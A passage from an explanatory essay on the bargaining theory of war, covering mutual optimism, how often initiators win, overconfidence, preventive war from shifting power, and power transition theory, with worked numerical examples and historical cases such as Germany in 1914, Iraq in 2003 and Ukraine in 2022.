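which is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6, in this example. War breaks out when B is optimistic enough to make the low offer and A is strong enough to refuse it.

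This optimism is milder than the kind Blainey describes. B thinks its chance of winning is 0.45 on average, and a strong A thinks its own is 0.7, so the two add up to 1.15. The excess of 0.15 is less than the combined cost of war, 0.2, so there are still divisions that both would prefer to war. B does not offer one because it hopes A will accept less.

Once A refuses, B learns that A is strong and wishes it had offered 0.6. Fey and Ramsay argue that mutual optimism therefore does not really cause the war, since B is no longer optimistic when the fighting starts. Slantchev and Tarar reply that with three or more possible levels of strength, B may still be optimistic after a refusal and make another low offer. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) accept that either side may be able to start a war alone, but argue that in such models war and mutual optimism can each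 occur without the other.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. On the substance, Slantchev and Tarar seem right that a model of crises must let a state attack without its rival's consent. The dice game is still a warning to governments, because an enemy's readiness to fight is evidence about its strength. Leaders who stay just as confident after seeing that readiness are either gambling, as B does, or failing to take the evidence into account.

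### How often initiators win

If confident states started wars and their confidence was justified, initiators should usually win. Researchers who have counted how often initiators win get quite different answers, and they counted different sets of wars. *Beginners and Winners* (Wang and Ray, 1994) covers wars involving great powers since 1495. Lindley and Schildkraut, who report its results, examined all large interstate wars from 1815 to 1991, including those between smaller states. Lebow's figure covers the wars of great and rising powers since 1648.

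| Study | Wars included | Period | Share won by initiators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ray | About 105 wars involving great powers | 1495–1991 | 56%, 52%, 53%, 74% and 67% in successive centuries |
| Lebow | 94 wars involving great or rising powers | Since 1648 | About half |
| Lindley and Schildkraut | 79 large interstate wars | 1815–1991 | 55% overall, 43% since 1900, 33% since 1945 |

States that started great-power wars won more often as the centuries passed, but those that started large wars of any kind have won much less often since 1900. Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that leaders now miscalculate more than they used to. The 23 wars they count since 1945 are a small sample for that conclusion, since changing the outcome of one would move the win rate by more than four percentage points.

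The measured success rate of initiators also depends on definitions. The data set that Lebow (2010) describes often lists several initiators for one war, and it records draws as well as wins and losses. If initiators win 50 wars, lose 30 and draw 20, their success rate is 50 per cent with draws included and 62.5 per cent without them. The rate can also depend on where one war is said to end and another to begin. Germany defeated Poland within weeks in 1939 but lost the world war that followed, so the same attack can count as a victory or a defeat.

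Even a perfect count of wars won and lost would not show whether confidence causes war, because it would leave out disputes that were settled without one. Suppose one state threatens another in each of 100 disputes. In 50 of them, the threatening state would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, and its opponent always concedes. In the other 50, the odds are even, and 20 lead to war. The threatening states win about 10 of those 20 wars, or 50 per cent, but they would have won about 70 per cent if all 100 disputes had led to war. The wars they were most likely to win are missing from the record because their opponents conceded. This is a selection effect, meaning that the cases we can observe differ systematically from those we can't.

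Leaders who choose their wars carefully create the opposite selection effect, because they avoid wars they would probably lose. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argue in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies do this better than other states because elected leaders fear the consequences of defeat. But *Does Democracy Make Us More Victorious or More Cautious?*, an analysis of all interstate wars from 1816 to 1982, found that democracies were more likely to win both when they started a war and when they were attacked. Since a state under attack did not choose its war, careful selection cannot be the whole explanation, and democracies may also fight better.

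Researchers would need to know how confident leaders were, both in crises that ended peacefully and in those that led to war, to learn whether confidence leads to war. They would also need many estimates made in advance to judge whether the confidence was justified. If leaders who put their chances at 70 per cent won about 70 per cent of their wars, their estimates would be sound despite the losses. Governments rarely write down such numbers and often keep important estimates secret.

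### Overconfidence

Surveys and experiments can partly fill this gap. In the largest test so far, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners judged the chances that various statements were true. One question was whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

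The officials were very overconfident. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. The error is larger at the top of the scale, so the officials were especially prone to believing things that were false. This tendency could produce mutual optimism without any secret information. If advisers tend to say yes too readily when asked whether their own side would win, two opposing governments may both get overconfident answers.

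The officials answered survey questions quickly, which is very different from planning a war, and two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. In an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that the analysts were underconfident, so careful analysis may produce the opposite error. The survey's relevance to war depends on whether leaders rely on that kind of analysis or on their first impressions. The survey's report argues that the George W. Bush administration relied on intuition when it assumed that American forces could easily stabilise Iraq after overthrowing Saddam Hussein.

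Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues tested the link between confidence and attack more directly in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). Volunteers predicted how they would rank among all the players, then played the leaders of two imaginary countries in a dispute over diamonds. On average they placed themselves well above the middle, which cannot be true of a whole group. Those who expected to rank highest were more likely to launch an unprovoked attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often.

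The experiment shows that overconfidence and aggression are correlated, at least in a game without real deaths. It doesn't establish that one causes the other, because the researchers did not manipulate players' confidence. A player who enjoys fighting may both expect to do well and attack more.

*Fortune Favours the Bold* (2011), by Johnson, Nils Weidmann and Lars-Erik Cederman, uses a computer simulation of competing states to explain why governments might remain overconfident even if overconfidence leads to failed wars. Overconfident states came to dominate because they attempted more conquests and gained enough from the successful ones to make up for the failures. States with accurate estimates passed up some wars that they would probably have won. The result depends on conquest bringing large gains, as it may have done for much of history. Lebow's finding that initiators now seldom achieve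 their political goals suggests that the same boldness is less likely to benefit states today.

### The promise of a quick victory

A leader can be confident of winning and still hesitate if the victory would take years. John Mearsheimer argued in *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) that the expected length of a war often decides whether one state with a large army attacks another. Deterrence is likely to fail when the attacker believes it can win quickly and with few losses, usually with a blitzkrieg, a fast armoured thrust that makes the defence collapse. It is likely to hold when the attacker expects a war of attrition, in which each side slowly wears the other down.

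Germany's attack on France is his clearest example. Hitler wanted to strike in the autumn of 1939, soon after defeating Poland, but many of his generals resisted. Their plan at the time would probably have gained some territory in Belgium and the Netherlands and led to a stalemate like that of the First World War. In early 1940 the army adopted a new plan to send its main armoured force through the Ardennes and cut off the Allied armies in the north. The generals' opposition faded, and Germany attacked in May. The balance of forces had changed little over the winter, but the Germans now had a plan that offered a quick victory.

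Hitler had wanted to attack before he had a promising way to do it, so the new plan removed an obstacle to a goal he already had.

If easy attacks generally caused wars, wars should be more common when technology favours the attacker. Fearon compared that idea with the history of European wars in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) and found "decidedly mixed" support. In its favour, the great powers have not fought each other directly in the nuclear age, when attacking has been least promising, and neighbouring states have been much more likely to fight than other states. But neighbours also have more to quarrel about, so the border effect may have little to do with how easy it is to attack.

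Mearsheimer's argument is about what a particular attacker believes, and those beliefs can be wrong whatever the technology. RAND's *The Aftermath of a Great Power War* examined ten great-power wars between 1853 and 1953 and found that leaders and planners had made serious errors of prediction in every one. They often misjudged who would join the war or how long it would last, which leaders can do even when they are right about the first opponent's strength. In 1950, for example, Stalin and Kim Il Sung assumed that the United States would not fight for South Korea. The study did not compare these wars with crises that ended peacefully, so we cannot tell whether predictions were any better in those.

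Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a recent case of an attacker that expected a quick victory. In the most detailed early account of Russia's plan, published by the British defence institute RUSI in November 2022, Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues concluded that Russia intended to complete the invasion in ten days and occupy Ukraine so that it could annex the country by August. The opening moves fit this account. Airborne troops tried to seize an airfield just outside Kyiv on the first day, and armoured columns drove towards the capital without preparing for prolonged resistance. On 26 February the state news agency RIA Novosti published, and then removed, an article that treated the war as already won.

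This evidence is limited because the RUSI study relied heavily on data from Ukraine's general staff, and historians do not have the records of President Putin's deliberations. American officials shared Moscow's misjudgment, thinking that Kyiv could fall within days. Russian forces withdrew from the area around the city less than six weeks after attacking it.

The condition for war could hold even if Ukraine expected to lose. Suppose Russia put its chance of winning at 0.95 and its losses from fighting at 0.05 of the value of what was at stake, while Ukraine put its own chance of winning at only 0.3. Ukraine's losses would be terrible, but they might equal only 0.1 of the value it placed on its independence. The two sides' chances would add up to 1.25, exceeding 1 by 0.25. That is more than their combined losses of 0.15, so no deal could satisfy both.

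These numbers can explain why the two states might have failed to agree in 2022, but not why Russia wanted control of Ukraine or why it attacked when it did. Ukraine's army was much weaker in 2014, and a march on Kyiv would probably have met less resistance then. Russia seized Crimea and backed a war in the Donbas that year, but it did not try to take Kyiv.

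## When does a shift in power make war look better than waiting?

A government may start a preventive war at mediocre odds if it expects worse odds later. By 2022, several NATO countries were helping to train and equip Ukraine's army. If Russia's leaders expected that army to keep growing stronger, they had a reason to launch a full-scale invasion that year, even though they had not done so in 2014, when their odds were better.

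Worsening odds do not fully explain a war, because the rising state would usually rather not fight until it has grown stronger. It should be willing to make concessions to its rival in exchange for that time. But some of those concessions may not be due until the rising state is strong enough to refuse them.

### A promise the rising state will not keep

Two states dispute a good worth 1 today and another 1 tomorrow. The declining state has a 0.8 chance of winning a war today. War settles who owns the good on both days and destroys a share d of it each day. If d = 0.1, fighting today is worth

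0.8 × (1 − 0.1) × 2 = 1.44

If the declining state waits, it can receive at most the whole good today, worth 1. By tomorrow its chance of winning will have fallen to 0.4, so fighting would then be worth 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the rising state will leave it exactly that much. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.36 = 1.36. Attacking today is worth more, so the declining state attacks.

| Share destroyed by war (d) | Chance of winning tomorrow | Value of fighting today | Most that waiting can bring | Choice |
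|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.44 | 1.36 | Attack |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.44 | 1.54 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.28 | 1.32 | Wait |

The declining state prefers to wait if it declines only to 0.6, or if it declines as steeply as before but war destroys twice as much.

In the case that ends in war, both states would have preferred a deal that gave the declining state everything today and 0.45 tomorrow. The declining state would have received 1.45 in total, compared with the 1.44 it can expect from a war today, and the rising state would have received 0.55 instead of 0.36. But tomorrow the declining state will accept 0.36 rather than fight, so the rising state will have no reason to give it the other 0.09, and nobody can force it to.

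The declining state may be a status-quo state that would have no reason to attack if it knew its rival would stay content with the old division. The rival may be sincerely content today, but it cannot guarantee what it will want, or who will govern it, once it is stronger.

In the example, as in Fearon's model, the rising state makes tomorrow's demand. In Powell's version the declining state makes the offer, which gives the declining state a better deal. The rising state could get 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 by fighting tomorrow, so the declining state can offer 0.54 and keep 0.46. Waiting is then worth 1.46 to the declining state, and there is no war. If the declining state's chance of winning tomorrow falls to 0.3 instead of 0.4, the rising state can get 0.63 by fighting, which leaves at most 0.37 for the declining state. War today is then the better choice for the declining state whoever makes the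 offer, because the rising state would rather fight tomorrow than give up the share it would have to promise to prevent war today.

### How large and how fast

Powell derives a general condition for such wars. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is everything there is to divide minus what each state could secure by fighting.

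The condition is simplest when the dispute recurs forever, the shift happens once and is permanent, and both states care about the future almost as much as the present. Let q be the declining state's chance of winning now and s the amount by which it will fall. Fighting now gives the declining state q(1 − d) per period. If it waits, it must afterwards give the rising state its war value, so it keeps 1 − (1 − q + s)(1 − d). Fighting is better when

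s × (1 − d) > d

The left side is what the declining state loses by fighting later instead of now, and the right side is what avoiding war saves. If war destroys a tenth of the good, a fall of more than about 0.11 in the chance of winning leads to war. If it destroys a fifth, the fall must exceed 0.25.

These thresholds are lower than in the two-day example, where a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 did not make war look better than waiting. In a dispute without end, the declining state stays weaker permanently, but the rising state can hand over today's good only once to make up for it.

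The speed of a power shift matters because each year the rising state can give up at most that year's share of the disputed good. Suppose the whole good is worth 1 a year, both states value next year at nine-tenths of this year, war destroys a tenth of the good, and the rising state makes the demands. If the declining state has a 0.8 chance of winning, fighting now is worth 0.72 a year to it, or 7.2 in total once later years are discounted. If its chance falls by three percentage points a year, waiting a year is worth up to 7.24, so it waits. If its chance falls by four points a year, waiting is worth at most 7.16, so it attacks. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 would therefore lead to war if it happened in a single year, but at three points a year it would take a little over thirteen years and never give the declining state a reason to fight.

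Patience makes war more likely. If the two states valued next year at 0.95 of this year instead of 0.9, even the three-point decline would lead to war, because the declining state would give more weight to its later years of weakness. Patience has the opposite effect in many other models of cooperation, where people who expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to behave well.

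Powell finds the same mechanism in preemptive war. A state that keeps negotiating when it could strike first gives its rival the chance to strike, so its own prospects worsen immediately. The mechanism can also operate within a country. For example, a faction might govern a state that has a 0.6 chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the disputed good. Whoever governs keeps four-fifths of what the state has. A peaceful settlement would give the faction an even chance of staying in office, while victory would raise that chance to 0.8. The faction would therefore accept no less than about 0.73 of the good in a settlement, but the other state would concede at most 0.64. The domestic opposition could prevent the war by promising the faction a larger share after it lost office, but it cannot bind itself to that promise. The two states therefore fight even though power has not shifted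 between them.

### Arms a rival can see

So far this section has covered shifts that governments don't choose, such as those that might come from faster economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment, which a government can choose whether to make. They show that if rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds.

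To see why, suppose that in the two-day example the declining state holds 0.8 of the good, its rival holds 0.2, and the balance of power changes only if the rival arms. If the rival openly starts arming, it brings on a war that gives it only 0.36. If it doesn't arm, it keeps 0.2 today and can get 0.28 tomorrow, so it does better by not arming.

If a rival can arm in secret, it may hope to finish before anyone notices, and the other state, knowing this, has to act on suspicion. A rival that denies it is arming is unlikely to offer compensation for it, so the suspicious state can expect to keep only its present 0.8 today. Tomorrow it gets 0.72 if its suspicion was wrong and 0.36 if it was right. With war worth 1.44, attacking is the better choice if the state thinks the chance that its rival is arming is above 22 per cent. If war destroyed only a twentieth of the good, the threshold would be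 11 per cent.

A state can therefore rationally attack a rival that is probably not arming. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target a state that is not arming. When a state expects to win decisively with few losses, weak evidence of arming is enough for it to attack. Secret arming also becomes more dangerous for its rivals, so fewer of the states it suspects are arming.

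Debs and Monteiro use this argument to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States could not be certain that Iraq had given up its nuclear ambitions. American officials expected a short war with fairly small losses, and they thought a nuclear-armed Iraq would be much harder to contain. Given those beliefs, even doubtful evidence of a weapons programme could justify an attack. Investigators later found that Iraq had not had an active nuclear weapons programme since 1991.

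The theory fits the outcome, but it takes American beliefs as given, and those beliefs were part of the problem. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. Less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Washington also badly underestimated the cost of occupying the country. *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, by the political scientist David Lake, had already argued that the crucial errors before the war came more from leaders' cognitive biases than from their opponents' deliberate deception. If he is right, better concealed or better disclosed weapons would have made less difference than Debs and Monteiro's model implies. The model still explains why a government that was merely unsure about Iraq could have chosen war, but it doesn't show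 that the American government chose war for that reason.

### A shift that may never come

Uncertainty about future power can also prevent wars. Models usually assume that states know how power will shift. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states instead estimate future power from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities, and they update the estimate over time. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than when states foresee the shift.

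In the case that led to war, the declining state was certain that its chance of winning would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. Suppose it now thinks the probability of that fall is 50 per cent, and that its chance will otherwise stay at 0.8. If the rising state gives up the whole good today, waiting is worth 1 + 0.54 = 1.54, so the declining state waits. It attacks only if it thinks the probability of the fall is above about 78 per cent.

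The two results are compatible. Uncertainty about decline weakens the case for war if the state would otherwise have been sure of declining, but strengthens it if the state would otherwise have expected no decline. Either way, the appeal of war depends on how much power the state expects to lose and what it is offered for waiting.

### Concessions that change the balance

A rising state can offer to limit its own future strength, for example by accepting a smaller army or handing over a fortress. In the example above, it could agree to a limit that leaves the declining state with a 0.6 chance of winning tomorrow instead of 0.4. The declining state would then rather wait. The rising state would get nothing today and 0.46 tomorrow, which is still better than a war worth 0.36. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) cites a model by Thomas Chadefaux in which letting the two sides bargain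 over power itself can remove the commitment problem. However, the limit has to be hard to reverse or easy to check, because the declining state can't rely on a promise alone.

Concessions can make the weaker side less able to resist the next demand. At Munich in 1938, for example, Czechoslovakia lost its main border fortifications along with the Sudetenland. Fearon showed that a state facing a series of such demands need not fight at the start and may instead give way step by step. If each small concession changes the chances of victory only slightly, the stronger state keeps making demands that its opponent is just willing to accept, and they never fight.

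The result changes if taking one piece of territory, such as a mountain pass or a river line, causes a sudden jump in power. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can lead to war if the states are patient enough. Powell traces this to the assumption that war has a fixed, one-off cost, which becomes trivial beside an endless stream of benefits. If war destroys a share d of the benefits in every period, the jump has to be at least d ÷ (1 − d) to make war certain. That is about 0.11 if war destroys a tenth of the benefits, the same threshold as for a shift that comes from growth. Few mountain passes are likely to shift power between great powers by that much.

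### The price of an armed peace

A state may also attack because deterring its rival forever costs too much, even if the balance of power is stable. Suppose two equal states each hold half of a good worth 1 a year, and each has to spend 0.15 a year on its army to deter the other. Peace is then worth 0.35 a year to each. A war that destroys a tenth of the good is worth 0.45 a year to each, since each has an even chance of winning all that remains, and the winner no longer has to arm. Both would be better off if they disarmed, but neither can be sure that the other would keep an agreement to do so.

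President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when the Soviet Union was building its nuclear arsenal. He believed that the United States could deter an attack. But in a letter to his secretary of state, quoted by Powell, he wrote that paying for deterrence indefinitely would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He then asked whether duty to later generations might require starting a war at the best available moment. He never started one, and the United States paid for deterrence for nearly four more decades.

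In Powell's model, war ends with one side winning everything and the other eliminated, which removes the commitment problem. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2006) counts 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991, of which 67 ended without total military victory for either side. If two states can make peace while one of them still can't commit to honoring a deal, they should have been able to make peace before the war. Fighting must therefore help solve the commitment problem, but the standard theory doesn't explain how.

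Their own answer treats war as a series of battles, with negotiations before each one. A state that attacks while its rival expects peace gains a large advantage, but only for that battle. Peace holds if each side believes that a surprise attack would lead to a war long and costly enough to make it regret the attack. At first neither believes this, because both would want to settle soon after the first blow. As fighting uses up their resources, they have less to gain from continuing, and the threat of a long war eventually becomes credible, though by then both sides may have lost more than the prize was worth.

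In this model, a large and rapid shift in power is necessary for war but does not guarantee it. But the shift comes from surprise on the battlefield and lasts only one engagement. It is less clear how fighting would reassure a state that feared its rival's faster economic growth, unless the war stopped that growth or disarmed the rival.

### Commitment problems in the laboratory

Historians can seldom measure how much leaders cared about the future or what they thought their chances would be, but a researcher can set both in an experiment. Tingley ran an experiment based on Fearon's model, with 36 students in each of two groups.

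The students played anonymously in pairs. One proposed how to divide a good worth 1 point, and the other either accepted or chose a "war" that gave the winner the entire good in every later round. War cost each player 0.2 points. The proposer's chance of winning a war was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 from the second round on. After each round, the computer decided at random whether the pair would continue, with a probability of 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other. Players earned a dollar per point. In theory, when the game is likely to continue, the other player should choose war at once, because their chance of winning is about to fall. When the game is likely to end, the proposer should offer 0.73, and the other player should accept.

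Each student went through the full set of opponents twice. The table gives the share of first-round offers that ended in war.

| Offers counted | Chance of continuing 0.7 | Chance of continuing 0.3 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 54% | 55% | 0.38 |
| All offers, second time through | 63% | 51% | 0.08 |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, first time through | 43% | 24% | below 0.05 |
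| Offers of 0.7 or more, second time through | 61% | 35% | below 0.01 |

Players were much less likely to accept generous offers when they faced a longer future, as the theory predicts. Across all offers, the difference was smaller and appeared only once the players had some experience.

The theory did poorly at predicting the overall amount of fighting. It predicted that players in the short game would not fight in the first round, yet about half of their offers ended in war. Low offers explain some of this, since proposers in that group offered 0.63 on average the second time through, and it made sense to reject anything below 0.73. But over a third of offers of 0.7 or more also failed. Some players may have misunderstood the game or liked to gamble.

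The shift in power was also the same in both groups, so the experiment tests whether a longer future makes a given shift more dangerous, not Powell's claim that larger shifts are more dangerous.

In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), Kai Quek compared games with and without a commitment problem and found that conflict was much more common in games with one. Once power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. This comes closer to testing the mechanism, and it supports Powell's view that uncertainty does not fully explain war.

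Tingley sees no clear reason why experienced leaders would respond to a longer future in the opposite way from students, and he suspects they would learn the game faster. He tried to test the effect of knowledge by having students on a game theory course play either before or after a lecture on repeated games. Those who played after it were nine percentage points more likely to reject an average offer, but the margin of error ran from five points less likely to 25 points more likely.

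Student experiments can show that ordinary people respond to this incentive when they know the odds and the costs, but not how well a cabinet would estimate a rival's strength ten years ahead, when the probabilities are unknown and its intelligence services disagree. The students also risked only a few dollars of their own. A leader risks other people's lives and perhaps his own office, and may avoid a war even when the expected payoff favors fighting, or start one when it doesn't. We therefore cannot infer from the rejection rates how often declining great powers attack.

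## Have power shifts between great powers led to war?

Some power shifts between great powers have led to war and others have not. Germany outgrew Britain before 1914 and then fought it, while the United States outgrew Britain by much more and became its ally. Russia fell behind Germany in the 1870s and 1880s and accepted it. Scholars disagree about which state starts the wars. Some blame the rising state and others the declining one. According to a recent theory, states start wars when their rise is coming to an end.

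### Who attacks?

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski blamed the rising state for war. He proposed power transition theory in the 1950s and tested it two decades later with Jacek Kugler. In *The War Ledger* (1981), they argue that the strongest state and its friends decide who benefits from the international order. A country that grows strong later finds the benefits already allocated, and the established powers concede little. It becomes dissatisfied, and it may fight for a better place when it is nearly as strong as the leader. This reverses the older balance-of-power theory, in which equal strength keeps the peace and the stronger side is the likely aggressor.

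Organski and Kugler's theory does not easily explain when a rising state would attack, because such a state usually gains by waiting. Organski first expected the challenger to attack before it had caught up, but the wars he and Kugler studied came after it had overtaken the dominant state.

Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars come from dominant military powers that expect a deep and irreversible decline. Where there are several great powers, only a state clearly stronger than each of the others will risk such a war, because it may have to fight them all. Where there are only two, a state that is merely equal to its rival may attack. Robert Gilpin had made a related argument in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He argued that a declining leading state can find new resources or cut its commitments, but may be tempted to destroy the challenger while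 it still can. But he also thought that rising states try to change the international order once the gains exceed the costs.

In *The Dangers of Peak China*, Michael Beckley (2023) argues that a "peaking power", a state whose long boom has given way to a lasting slowdown, has both the means and the motive to expand. Fast growth raises the state's ambitions and alarms its rivals, and the slowdown then threatens those ambitions. A state that is still booming can wait, while one in steep decline often has to cut back.

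| Theory | Likely attacker | When war is likely | What the other theories do not predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transition | A dissatisfied rising state | Around the time it overtakes the leader | A satisfied riser overtakes in peace |
| Declining leader | The strongest military power | While it is still ahead but expects to fall | Even a status-quo state attacks |
| Peaking power | A state whose fast growth has slowed | After the slowdown, whether or not it is close to overtaking anyone | The danger rises as growth falls |

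### Counting overtakings

Organski and Kugler compared pairs of leading states between 1860 and 1975, in periods of about twenty years, and measured power by national output. They counted two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80 per cent of the stronger's output.

| Relation between the two states | Cases without war | Cases with war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
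| Equal, one overtakes the other | 5 | 5 |

All five cases of war involved an overtaking, but five of the ten overtakings passed without war. If overtaking made no difference, all five wars would involve one by chance only about 1.6 per cent of the time. That calculation assumes the cases are independent, which they are not, because a single world war can supply several warring pairs. The 50 per cent rate of war among overtakings is also very imprecise, since ten cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent.

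The pattern held only for contenders for the leading position. Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama later found that overtakings predicted war among all major powers, but they had also changed the method, the measure of power and the list of states, so nobody could tell which change produced the stronger result. In *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities*, De Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997) repeated the analysis with different measures of power and lists of states. They found substantial support for the theory, but the strength of that support depended heavily on which measure and list they used.

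Parity may also be dangerous for a reason unrelated to overtaking. Moul (2009) concludes in *Balances of Power and European Great Power War, 1815–1939* that parity encourages war. He starts from the fact that nobody can measure power precisely, which makes two states close in strength more prone to the mutual optimism that Blainey described.

Kim and Morrow, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), doubt that the moment when rivals become equal in power matters. In their model, a predictable shift has the same effect on a rising state's demands whether it brings that state to 70, 100 or 130 per cent of its rival's strength. The declining state can make concessions along the way, so grievances should not build up enough to cause a major war. A rising state is more willing to fight if it is dissatisfied, likes risk or expects war to do it little harm.

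In Kim and Morrow's model, no government starts a war that it expects to be long and bloody, which poses a problem for any theory of great wars. They answer that power transitions cause small wars, which become great ones when other powers join in. The First World War began with Austria's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. On this view, a power shift can explain why a war began, but explaining its scale requires looking at the alliances and disputes that drew in other powers. Allies also make power transitions harder to count, because a declining state can recruit them to delay the point at which its rival actually overtakes it.

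Dissatisfaction is harder to measure than power. Douglas Lemke and William Reed's *Regime types and status quo evaluations* (1996) tentatively links democracy to satisfaction with the existing order, which would help explain why democracies rarely or never fight each other. But Greve and Levy's *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War* argues that researchers still lack an adequate measure of dissatisfaction. They propose adding dissatisfaction with status, and apply the idea to Japan's war against China in 1894–95. Japan felt threatened by Chinese control over Korea, but it also resented its place in an East Asian hierarchy led by China and wanted Western governments to recognise it as a great power.

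### The Thucydides' Trap

Graham Allison popularized this debate in *Destined for War* (2017). He named the "Thucydides' Trap" after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Allison lists sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war. The four peaceful cases are Spain's rise against Portugal, America's against Britain, the Soviet Union's against the United States, and Germany's against Britain and France since 1990.

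The 75 per cent rate depends on which cases Allison includes. In the last case, Germany has been an ally of Britain and France throughout, so it is an odd example of rivals avoiding war. Japan in 1941 had a far smaller economy than the United States and was not about to displace it, yet Allison counts it among the wars. He also leaves out peaceful shifts, such as when Germany overtook Russia in the late nineteenth century or China overtook Japan around 2010. Adding eight such shifts would reduce the rate from 12 in 16 to 12 in 24, or 50 per cent. Historians notice power shifts that ended in war more readily than those that didn't, so a list drawn from well-known rivalries tends to overstate the danger.

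Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent avoided part of this problem by choosing their cases without looking at whether war followed. *Graceful Decline?* (2011) covers all eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking by economic output and stayed down. In at least eleven cases, and perhaps as many as fifteen, the declining state retrenched, meaning it cut military spending, gave up commitments or passed burdens to its allies. Six of the fifteen later recovered their rank, but none of the three that did not retrench recovered theirs.

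These figures count against a general rule that declining powers become aggressive. They are weaker evidence that retrenchment is safe, because states with friendly neighbours can cut back more easily than states with a hostile army on the border. Copeland could reply that his theory covers only dominant military powers facing steep decline, a much smaller group.

Beckley looked at every great power in the past 150 years whose rapid growth gave way to a long slowdown. Al Majalla's *The United States Should Fear a Faltering China* puts the number at nearly a dozen. None became more moderate, and most repressed dissent and expanded abroad. After the depressions of the late nineteenth century, the United States raised tariffs, built a large navy and seized territory in Latin America and East Asia. Russia occupied parts of Manchuria and Korea around 1900. When Japan's postwar boom faded in the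 1970s, it relied on trade and diplomacy instead of expansion. Beckley attributes this partly to open world markets.

He counts cases of expansion, which is much more common than great-power war. To show that peaking powers are the most dangerous states, he would also need to count expansion by states that kept growing. Prussia, for example, fought Denmark, Austria and France between 1864 and 1871 while its industry was booming. The timing also fits his argument poorly in the most important case, Germany, whose economy collapsed after 1929 but had been growing quickly for six years when Hitler invaded Poland.

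### Germany in 1914

Supporters of all three theories claim the First World War as evidence. Germany was a rising state with a grievance against a British-led order, and by the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates its output passed Britain's shortly before the war. It was also the strongest military power on the continent and feared falling behind Russia. In *Danger Zone* (2022), Beckley and the historian Hal Brands treat Germany before 1914 as a peaking power and use it, along with Japan before 1941, as a warning about China. The conclusions they draw from these analogies are the most significant of the book's contestable claims, according to Responsible Statecraft (2022). Germany's output was still growing in 1913, so any peak was in its position relative to its rivals more than in its economy.

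We can separate the theories by asking whom the German leaders feared. Russia had begun a programme that would enlarge its peacetime army by about two-fifths by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the German border faster. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could mobilise, so faster Russian mobilisation threatened the plan. The secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, had urged a preventive war in the late spring of 1914, because Russia would be too strong in two or three years.

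This fits Copeland's theory better than Organski's. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, also tried to bargain for British neutrality on 29 July, which would have been strange if Germany's aim was to overthrow British leadership.

Historians still disagree about how far fear of Russia explains Germany's decision. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that the German government wanted to expand and used the crisis to do so. Others think it took a calculated risk, hoping for a quick Austrian victory over Serbia while Russia stayed out. On 28 July the Kaiser thought that Serbia's answer to the Austrian ultimatum had removed every reason for war, and suggested that Austria stop at Belgrade. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility among several governments. Jagow's account dates from after the war, when it was useful for Germans to claim a defensive motive.

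The German army's pessimism seems to be well established, but it had existed for years before 1914. At a meeting in December 1912, Moltke wanted war "the sooner the better", but Admiral Tirpitz asked for another eighteen months to prepare the navy, and Germany did not attack then. Fear of decline made its leaders more willing to accept a European war in 1914, but a crisis in the Balkans gave them the occasion, and they might have kept waiting without it.

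### Britain and the United States

By Maddison's estimates, American output passed Britain's in the early 1870s and was more than twice as large by 1913. Britain responded with a series of concessions. In 1895 the United States demanded that Britain submit its border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and President Cleveland hinted at war in a message to Congress that December. Britain agreed to arbitration and so accepted Washington's right to intervene, although the arbitrators gave Britain most of the disputed land in 1899. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to an equal part in any canal across Central America. In 1903 the British member of a tribunal on the Alaskan border sided with the Americans against Canada.

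The bargaining model explains much of why Britain and the United States avoided war. Their disputes were divisible, none of the concessions brought the United States much closer to threatening Britain itself, and the power shift took decades. War would have been very damaging for Britain, which could hardly defend Canada and needed its navy nearer home as Germany built a battle fleet.

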